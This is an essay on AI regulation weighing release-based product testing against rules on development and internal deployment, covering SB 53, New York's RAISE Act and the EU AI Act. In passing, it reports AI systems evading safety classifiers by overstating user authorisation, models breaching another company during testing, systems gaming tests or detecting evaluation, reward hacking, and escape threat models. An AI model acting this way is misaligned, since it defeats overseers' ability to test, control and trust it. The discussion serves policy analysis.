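# Regulating AI development as a source of earlier safety information

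## How product testing is meant to catch unsafe AI, and what it misses

Development-process regulation places legal duties on a company while it plans, trains, tests or internally uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model, whether or not it ever releases the model. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. So far, the rules for these models mainly cover their release to customers or the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared four frameworks that American and European lawmakers had enacted or proposed by the end of 2025. They traced the emphasis on release to assumptions inherited from the regulation of ordinary goods: that development ends before use begins, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that legal duties start when a product enters the market.

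Critics of product testing argue that tests on a finished model may reveal little about how it will act later, and that a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Some of them conclude that regulators should look earlier, at training runs, computing power and companies' own use of their models. Looking earlier may not yield better information, though, because much of what makes a finished model hard to judge also applies to an unfinished one.

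### The stages of a model's life

Before training a frontier model, a company decides how much data and computing power to use and what it wants the model to do. There is nothing to test yet, so evidence about safety consists of forecasts. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay by METR, which evaluates frontier models, urges companies to forecast what future models will be able to do and to avoid building any that their safeguards cannot handle.

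The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the following stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean the training data. Their choices at this stage already affect safety. For instance, researchers have shown that filtering the data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. The model then goes through pretraining, where it processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. During pretraining, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test long before training ends.

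In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so this stage routinely produces a good deal of safety evidence. A system card (the safety report that a developer publishes about a model) from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has separate sections on monitoring the model's behaviour during training, on an assessment before internal deployment, and on reports from pilot use.

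Next, engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, content filters and web access, which can change what the model can do. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI that added tools and supporting software can give a model dangerous abilities, including deception and offensive hacking.

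The developer may then deploy the model internally, which Kwon and Casper define as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike in development, the system is used for real work. Internal deployment may precede release, run alongside it or never lead to it. Employees often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may let them read private code, write new code and launch training runs. Observing this work provides evidence that no prepared test contains. Anthropic reported that monitoring internal deployment had caught rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

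User feedback, further monitoring and updates follow release. Safety evidence can appear at every stage, but before release the company holds nearly all of it.

### Feedback loops, and why they work for brakes

A feedback loop in regulation is a cycle in which someone observes results, compares them with a standard and uses the comparison to change what happens next. The definition draws on *The Government of Risk* (2001), a study by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin of nine British systems for controlling risks, from dangerous dogs to pesticide residues in food. The book divides the control of risk into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019).

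Colin Scott's *Regulating Everything* traces this way of thinking to biology and to cybernetics, the science of control systems. A human body performs all these functions itself, but in regulation different institutions usually divide them: a legislature or minister writes the rule, an agency monitors, and a court imposes the penalty. This division makes it easy for the loop to break. An agency may have a clear standard but no way to detect a breach, or it may detect one but be unable to correct it. Scott observes that both happen frequently.

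Testing a finished car can reveal unsafe brakes in time to fix them before the car is sold. A standard sets the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed. A tester drives the car on a track and measures its stopping distance. If the car takes too long to stop, the manufacturer changes the brakes and keeps the car off the market until it passes.

The arrangement depends on two facts about cars. Brakes work on a test track much as they do on a road, so test results predict later performance. A faulty brake line also poses little risk to the public until the car is on public roads, so testing the car before it leaves the factory is early enough. METR gives crash tests, choking-hazard tests for toys and clinical trials of medical devices as similar cases, in which the main risk of the product falls on the consumer.

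### Korzekwa's argument

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, published by the research group AI Impacts in February 2023, Rick Korzekwa argued that advanced AI lacks both of these features. He used the term "product safety model" for policies in which a company builds an AI system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Such policies may include some rules about development, but their main feedback comes from the behaviour of the completed system. His example is a diagram in a 2022 US Department of Defense report, in which formal evaluation begins only after a stage labelled "Acquisition/Development".

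His argument starts from the premise that nobody can yet evaluate a fully developed AI reliably. He supports this with several small cases. One programmer's image classifier scored very well because it had evolved to time how long each picture took to arrive, and the pictures came from two databases of different speeds. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. An evolutionary algorithm designed a circuit that worked in a way the researchers could not explain. In an experiment with simulated evolution, the researcher Charles Ofria measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The digital organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there.

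These are toy systems, and people retell such stories because they are striking. They show that a system can pass a test for the wrong reason, but not how often modern language models do. Later research on large models is more relevant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. In one study it cites, models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that real tasks often have fuzzy goals and complex surroundings that are hard to reproduce in tests. Some models can also tell a test from real use, though Anthropic found that this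 ability, called evaluation awareness, had only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5.

The premise is too strong as a general rule, though. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method tried at OpenAI. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. An automated grader then measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools, and the researchers used these rates to forecast the rates after release. Across 60 comparisons from three model releases, most of them retrospective, forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.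 When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all categories. For disallowed content, the only category where the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning reward in training through a loophole), but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over all 20 categories, the method did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better only where behaviour had changed. The forecasts also covered ordinary ChatGPT conversations, one reply at a time, and excluded business customers and coding agents. So a developer can forecast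 common misbehaviour in everyday chat fairly well from a finished model, but this study offers little reassurance about rare or strategic misbehaviour, which worries Korzekwa most.

Korzekwa's other premise is that an unsafe AI can cause substantial harm before deployment. A system that plans towards a goal may benefit from influence outside its training and testing environment, and he expects such planning to become normal as capabilities grow. Confining such a system is difficult. It might copy itself or break into other computers if it has internet access, or manipulate staff or exploit a hardware flaw if it doesn't. He notes that escape may not require great intelligence, since malicious software with none has long spread between computers. Once outside, the system could do as much damage as if its release had been approved. The product safety model protects people by granting influence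 only to systems that have passed a test, so it doesn't protect them from a system that gains influence without permission.

Much of this was conjecture in 2023, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, as Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The premise would hold even if models stayed under control, because thieves might steal a model and employees might misuse one, as METR points out. A rule that starts at release is especially poorly suited to preventing theft. A company can end the risks of use by switching a model off, but the model remains worth stealing as long as the company stores a copy.

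Internal deployment strengthens the case further. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Kwon and Casper describe this use as upstream of release, because a model that helps build its successors affects what the public later receives, and when. One of Anton Leicht's main objections to product rules, in *AI Is Not A Product*, is that they do not cover internal deployment. Since Korzekwa wrote, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have explicitly addressed internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that neither defines key terms such as "extensively", which help determine when the duties apply.

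### What the argument leaves open

Korzekwa says he may have misunderstood some proposals and is not an expert on real product safety law. He finds it plausible that an effective system would include rules of this type, especially early on, but he objects to relying on them alone. METR and CFG take much the same position. METR considers testing before release likely to be necessary, and CFG calls it "necessary but not sufficient".

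He also does not propose an alternative, partly to keep the essay narrow and partly because he is unsure which approaches are viable. Instead, he gives guiding principles, mainly that verifying the safety of highly capable AI is an unsolved problem and that the risk to the public begins during development. These principles describe a gap in product rules but do not show that development rules would fill it.

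His own reasoning gives some grounds for doubt. The unreliable evidence he describes includes behaviour observed "during development and testing", and he notes that evaluating an AI in training presents the same difficulties. An inspector who watches a half-trained model may therefore be no better able to judge its safety than one who tests the finished version. To improve on product testing, development rules would have to produce a different kind of evidence, or similar evidence at a time when people can make better use of it.

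### Testing before release and learning from use

Discussions of product safety often conflate evaluation before release with learning from use. Testers choose the conditions for evaluation before release, and a bad result can stop the release. Learning from use begins afterwards, under conditions nobody chose, when a bad result can lead only to a repair, a restriction or a withdrawal. Car makers, for example, test brakes before sale and recall cars when a fault turns up on the road. Korzekwa's definition concerns evaluation before release.

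CFG notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users, and that people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. Both failures count against the tests before release, which did not prevent them. But learning from use worked as intended, since the failures came to light quickly once the public had access. After such a discovery, a developer can update a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that it has published for anyone to download.

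Learning from use also requires users who can speak freely about what they find. Kwon and Casper list the signals that follow release: user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal deployment produces none of these, and outsiders learn only what the company discloses. If a company keeps its strongest model in-house, a testing rule triggered by release never applies, and the public has no chance to notice the model's faults.

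The OpenAI forecasts depend on both testing before release and data from use after it. Williams and colleagues tested new models before release on conversations from users of older ones, then repeated their measurements after release to see how far off their predictions had been. The predictions were weaker, though still informative, when they used a public collection of chats instead. Data from past use can therefore improve a test before release if the next model does roughly the same work as the last, but it helps less if the model does something new.

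### Three questions for an earlier loop

Policymakers who wait for evidence from use may leave society exposed, but if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma." Regulating the development process might shorten the wait, depending on the answers to three questions.

A measurement on a checkpoint, or a record of how a company trained a model, is useful only if it helps predict what the model will do later, after more training and in settings the developer did not foresee.

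The usefulness of a safety warning depends on its lead time, the interval between the warning reaching someone who can act and the harm it warns of. A report that arrives once a model is already running experiments inside the company may leave very little lead time.

The value of testing before release depends on whether the results are reported honestly and whether anyone acts on them. At that stage the developer holds most of the evidence and has commercial reasons to keep it private and to move fast. Even an accurate warning has no effect unless the person who receives it is able and willing to make the company change what it is doing.

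## The case for regulating products and uses only

Some researchers think the law should govern what people do with AI, and doubt that regulators need to look much earlier than that. They think use reveals dangers that no laboratory test can anticipate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the fullest account of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider regulators' "emphasis on AI use over development" appropriate, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

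### Why a model has no fixed level of safety

In an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing as their first example. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious content is all on the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To guarantee that a model never helps a phisher, its developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails, including honest marketing emails.

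The same difficulty arises with biological weapons, because most of what an attacker would ask a model concerns ordinary synthetic biology. It also arises with disinformation. They cite research that found true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did, so even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help a propagandist. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

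If harm depends on who uses a model and for what, testing the model alone cannot establish that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences placed where attacks can be intercepted, such as in email filters and in checks on people who order dangerous biological materials. They also favour reviewing a customer's past queries. An analyst who can read hundreds of them, and perhaps see the resulting attack, has far more evidence of the customer's purpose than is available to a model responding to a single request.

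Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking than to misuse. A published reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that training models to refuse harmful requests has reduced harmful outputs and slows down casual attackers.

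Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a harder case for this view. About 50 partner organisations tried the model in spring 2026. According to R&D World (2026), it flagged more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on its own. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so the harm depends on who has it first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the ability is a property of the model, and Anthropic knew enough about it to restrict access from the start. Testing before release can therefore show how much is at stake without predicting how people will use the model.

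### What early rules would cost

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-wrote an influential early paper on training language models, reaches a similar conclusion from how models work. As Howard (2024) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, training produces a list of numbers, called weights, which do nothing until someone connects them to inputs and outputs. He would regulate only the running systems that people build with the weights. Testers can examine how such a system behaves, its operator can add human oversight and monitoring, and the law already forbids many misuses of it, such as theft.

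Howard was criticizing SB 1047, a California bill sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very large models to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm and, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. Howard objected that no developer can show a general-purpose model to be safe before publishing its weights, because anyone can retrain it with little computation. He pointed to Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers repeated official positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. After other developers retrained it for about 0.03% of its original training time, its answers contradicted those positions. Under an amendment that Wiener had announced, the original developer would have remained responsible unless the retraining used more than 25% of the original computation.

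A duty to prove safety would thus amount to a ban on publishing the strongest models. Companies would keep them as closed commercial products, and outside researchers would lose access to the weights they need to study how models work and fail. Both effects would begin before any model had hurt anyone. After publishing the essay, Howard learned that the bill's drafters had always meant its definition to cover systems, so part of his complaint concerned a drafting error. His point about retraining doesn't depend on the bill's wording, but it also creates a problem for his argument, because it means that nobody can rely on the safeguards in a published model.

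Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count predictions of AI catastrophe among these beliefs. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses.

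Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly for reasons similar to Howard's. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) from the Office of the Governor of California faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It said the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes him as agreeing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but insisting that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science". Senator Wiener replied in a statement from his office that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions.

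Only part of the message supports regulating use alone. The complaint about smaller models concerns which models a law should cover, and lawmakers could address it by extending the duties that apply during development to more models.

### How the loop closes after release

On this view, companies correct faults found after release. If a fault has hurt someone, a court or regulator makes whoever is responsible pay, which gives every company in the market a reason to look for faults before they do damage.

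Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a children's medicine whenever a parent gives the child's weight in pounds. None of the testers tried pounds, but hundreds of parents do within days of release. One of them notices that the answer contradicts the label and complains. The pharmacy finds the conversation in its records, reproduces the error, adds a step that converts the units, and checks that the answer now agrees with the label. Because the chatbot runs on the pharmacy's own servers, every later customer gets the corrected version once the pharmacy updates it. A family whose child fell ill can sue and use the stored conversation as evidence.

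The feedback loop works here because the label sets a clear standard and parents can see when an answer differs from it. The pharmacy also controls every copy of the chatbot, and after the first mistakes, however serious for one family, there is still time to protect everyone else. The loop might fail if any of these conditions were missing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main real example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which introduced its cars cautiously, leads the industry in safety. Its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, the fourth company in the example, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped cause these commercial results. Four companies are too few to prove it, but the loss of Cruise's licence is a plain case of a regulator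 acting on evidence from use. It also shows that regulating use can involve requiring permission, since Cruise had needed the licence to operate.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where the loop failed. When a car crashes, investigators can usually connect the crash to a fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to establish whether a recommendation algorithm has harmed its users, and the answer remains contested after years of research. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

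Liability is attractive as feedback because nobody has to predict the harm. A court examines what happened, and the prospect of paying damages makes a company consider costs that it would otherwise leave to others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that American meatpacking, mining and steamboat companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation stopped them from passing on those costs. They think liability suits AI better than rules based on risks estimated in advance, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful technology.

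The difficulty is greater for misuse, because a criminal, rather than the developer, directly harms the victim. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost, but in *AI safety is not a model property* they admit that "we have no tool to enforce that" in law. As a first step, they suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

Liability may also be slow compared with the technology. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A lawsuit that takes years to decide will often concern a model the company has long since replaced. It may also depend on information from inside the company. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing risks to minors.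 To prove concealment, the state must show what OpenAI knew and when it knew it.

Less information from use is available than the theory requires. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and notes that the public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which are a selective source. Companies' own records are richer, as OpenAI's forecasts from past conversations show, but outsiders seldom see them.

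### A voluntary check just before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which added a US government check shortly before release. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This early access is meant to help the partners strengthen their defences. The order states that its section on these measures does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

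Supporters of regulating use can accept much of this. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight Institute, when the order was still a rumour. They ranked voluntary evaluations low on their scale of extraordinary interventions and thought that, "done well", the evaluations could give defenders more time. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that under the voluntary design major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

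Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unresolved questions about it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release instead of early versions. If so, the government sees a nearly finished product and learns little about its development. One reported provision does cover the company's internal use of the model. During the review, employees would have limited access to it, and the company would keep detailed logs of who used it.

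The first public test of the new policy came before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after another company reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* tentatively identified that company as Amazon. The controls barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic found this so difficult to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed more requests to weaker models. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto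 Licensing System* (2026). The government cleared a broad launch in July.

In the Fable case, an outsider soon found a flaw, and Anthropic could quickly withdraw and change the model because it ran on the company's own computers. But there was no known safety standard for the model to meet. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that "no one knows what made [the models] too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. It says the government justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation, and that Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have the controls lifted. Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, says the administration itself did not seem to know what it required.

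The government has a reason for some of this secrecy, since a detailed public test of hacking ability could guide attackers, as Campus Technology notes in *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies consistently. Officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the procedure and the reasons for a decision, and offer a way to appeal. Without these, a developer whose model fails learns only that it failed, and other developers may learn nothing.

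### Models that are never released

A law that regulates uses can also cover a model that stays inside the company. Howard includes internal use in his definition of deployment and sees no safety reason to treat it differently from use by customers. He also counts a training run as deployment if engineers connect the model to outside systems during the run. Under that definition, the rules for a public chatbot could also apply to an internal research assistant or a safety test on a live network.

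This settles which activities the law could cover, but not how a regulator would find out about them. An internal model has no outside users who could complain as the pharmacy's customer did, and people it harms outside the company may not know that a model was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and whistleblower protections, all of which could help. But a law that makes a company report what happens during internal use already regulates the development process, so supporting one would bring the use-based view closer to its critics' position.

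In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary caution to limit the danger, because organisations give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical tasks. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. AI developers may not be this cautious with their own models, which they increasingly use to automate research. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during safety testing, when a system is supposed to show that it can be trusted.

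### Harms that cannot be undone

Correction after release does not help if the first failure is catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a very powerful company with a poor safety record might eventually go out of business, but "might take down civilization with it". They see this risk mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power.

Kapoor and Narayanan's general answer is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Even with a model's help, someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, and these measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Restrictions on models, by contrast, might delay access to a dangerous capability by only a few months, since open models soon catch up. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan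 also note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed humans for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders put them to good use.

This reply is strongest where an attack requires slow physical steps that others can block. But it depends on governments building the defences in time, and the same essay calls their record so far "underwhelming". A few months may also be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, as early access under the executive order is meant to allow.

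Publishing a model's weights is another irreversible step. Howard replies that publication harms no one directly and that the law can punish those who later misuse the model, though he concedes that it "can't actually control what people do". Narayanan and Kapoor would compare each open model with the tools already available. A study they took part in found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in making non-consensual sexual images. The cybersecurity finding predates Mythos, so it is weak evidence about the risk from an open model of similar ability.

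*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophe from a misaligned AI, one that acts against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. It treats the possibility that a model behaves well only until it has gained power as an engineering problem, which developers can address with better detection and several layers of defence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects this view. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable of things it is now assumed to be unable to do. Much therefore depends on how fast AI advances. Regulators can learn about larger failures from small ones if progress is gradual, but if it is abrupt, the first serious failure may already be a catastrophe.

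Even on the gradual view, defenders need warning of what attackers will be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to find out what attacks the newest models make possible, so that others can prepare. They doubt that developers will look hard. A company that discovered its model could automate an attack it had no way to prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous tool, which gives it a reason not to find out. They therefore want outside parties to lead the testing.

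## The case for mandatory reports from inside development

Developers learn a good deal about their models long before outsiders do. Supporters of mandatory reporting think governments need this information to write sound safety standards, so a developer's first legal duty should be to share it. Reporting demands less of companies than a permit system would, because a company that files its reports can keep training and using its models while officials learn enough to decide whether stricter rules are worthwhile.

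California's legislature reasoned similarly when it passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. The law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to building "a robust and transparent evidence environment". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a response to the evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers risk acting too early or too late. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

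### From incident databases to internal-use reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out an early and detailed version of the argument. Three of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the argument came partly from inside the industry. The paper pointed out that the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. It did not track near misses, vulnerabilities or risks that developers foresaw, which officials would need to know about to act before a model hurts anyone. Regulators had often been unprepared as a result. Early drafts of the EU AI Act, for instance, did not address general-purpose models.

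Kolt and colleagues also expected reporting to change how companies behave, since a developer that must share its test results has a reason not to rush. And officials could respond to particular findings. If a company reported that a model had new biological capabilities, government experts could propose further tests or safeguards.

The proposal would send different information to different recipients. Only governments would see descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, including the computing power, data and training objectives, because these are commercially sensitive. Test results, near misses and details of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own reports. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. For instance, a method for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both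 a safeguard and a commercial asset. They also say that governments would have to develop the expertise to understand the reports, the security to protect them and the authority to respond.

An executive order by President Biden required developers to tell the federal government about their training of very large models until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several states have since passed their own reporting laws.

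By 2026, proposals had begun to focus on internal deployment. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note that companies use their strongest models for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If companies report only at release, their reports reach officials after this period has ended. Delaney and colleagues add that reports on how far a company has automated its own research could give governments early notice that AI progress is speeding up.

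### What companies must report

Three sets of rules now require some reporting from inside AI companies. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which copies most of SB 53's text, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way of complying with the Act.

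SB 53 applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The European rules are strictest for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale.

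Under both state laws, a large developer must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. California's definition covers harms that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change within 30 days. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California's bill sets no specific standard for any of this and requires a developer only to explain "whether and how" it manages the risk. A company with a weak plan can therefore comply by describing it accurately and following it.

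California's law also requires developers to publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, covering the model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of the risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* In Europe, signatories of the Code send a more detailed Model Report to the European AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, when they place a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

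A large developer in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". New York has the same requirement, but developers there send the summaries to an office in its Department of Financial Services. The summaries are confidential. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online guide, says the law has suddenly made an emergency agency "an important governing body for frontier AI".

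Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California, within 72 hours in New York, and within 2 to 15 days under the European Code, depending on severity. The two states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports in both states must note whether the incident involved internal use, and the European duty applies even to a model that the company never releases. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests. The state's governor and legislators can receive them, possibly with redactions, and its Office of Emergency Services writes an annual summary without company names.

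Each state has one useful provision that the other lacks. New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. California protects employees who manage critical safety risks when they report concerns. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on what the company has done about each disclosure.

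Neither state adopted the earliest item on Kolt and colleagues' list, a description of upcoming training runs. New York officials will know which companies build frontier models, but the law does not require them to say what they are about to train. The regular reports start with internal use, after most of the training is over.

### Which models the rules cover

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that could let internal deployment escape these rules, and the first is unclear scope. Both state laws require a developer to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the hours of use, the number of employees using the model, how closely the model is connected to the company's other systems, or how much the company relies on its results. A company could describe months of daily use as development and put off the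 review.

A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a different flaw. It would require every developer of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme, but its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that does not comply. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban could not apply to a model kept inside the company.

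Kwon and Casper suggest that legal duties could apply when a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would still need the company to tell them when it did any of these things. They could more easily check a limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model, though that figure might be a poor measure of the danger.

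### The European research exemption

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A company that keeps a model in-house might argue that it never does either, and that the exemption therefore lasts as long as the model stays in-house.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption more narrowly. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use", so on this reading the exemption ends once staff start using the system for real work. Training and experiments before that point would remain exempt. Kwon and Casper take the same view, but they rely on a memorandum by Apollo's Matteo Pistillo, so their agreement adds little independent support. They think a separate exemption, for systems built solely for scientific research,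 covers, for example, a model made to study how deception arises, but not one that speeds up commercial product development.

The Act's distinction between AI systems and general-purpose AI models complicates the narrow reading. The "own use" wording concerns systems, while for models the Act's main provision on scope mentions only placing them on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, helps to address this by treating a model as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, since a company usually has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before the model can do useful work.

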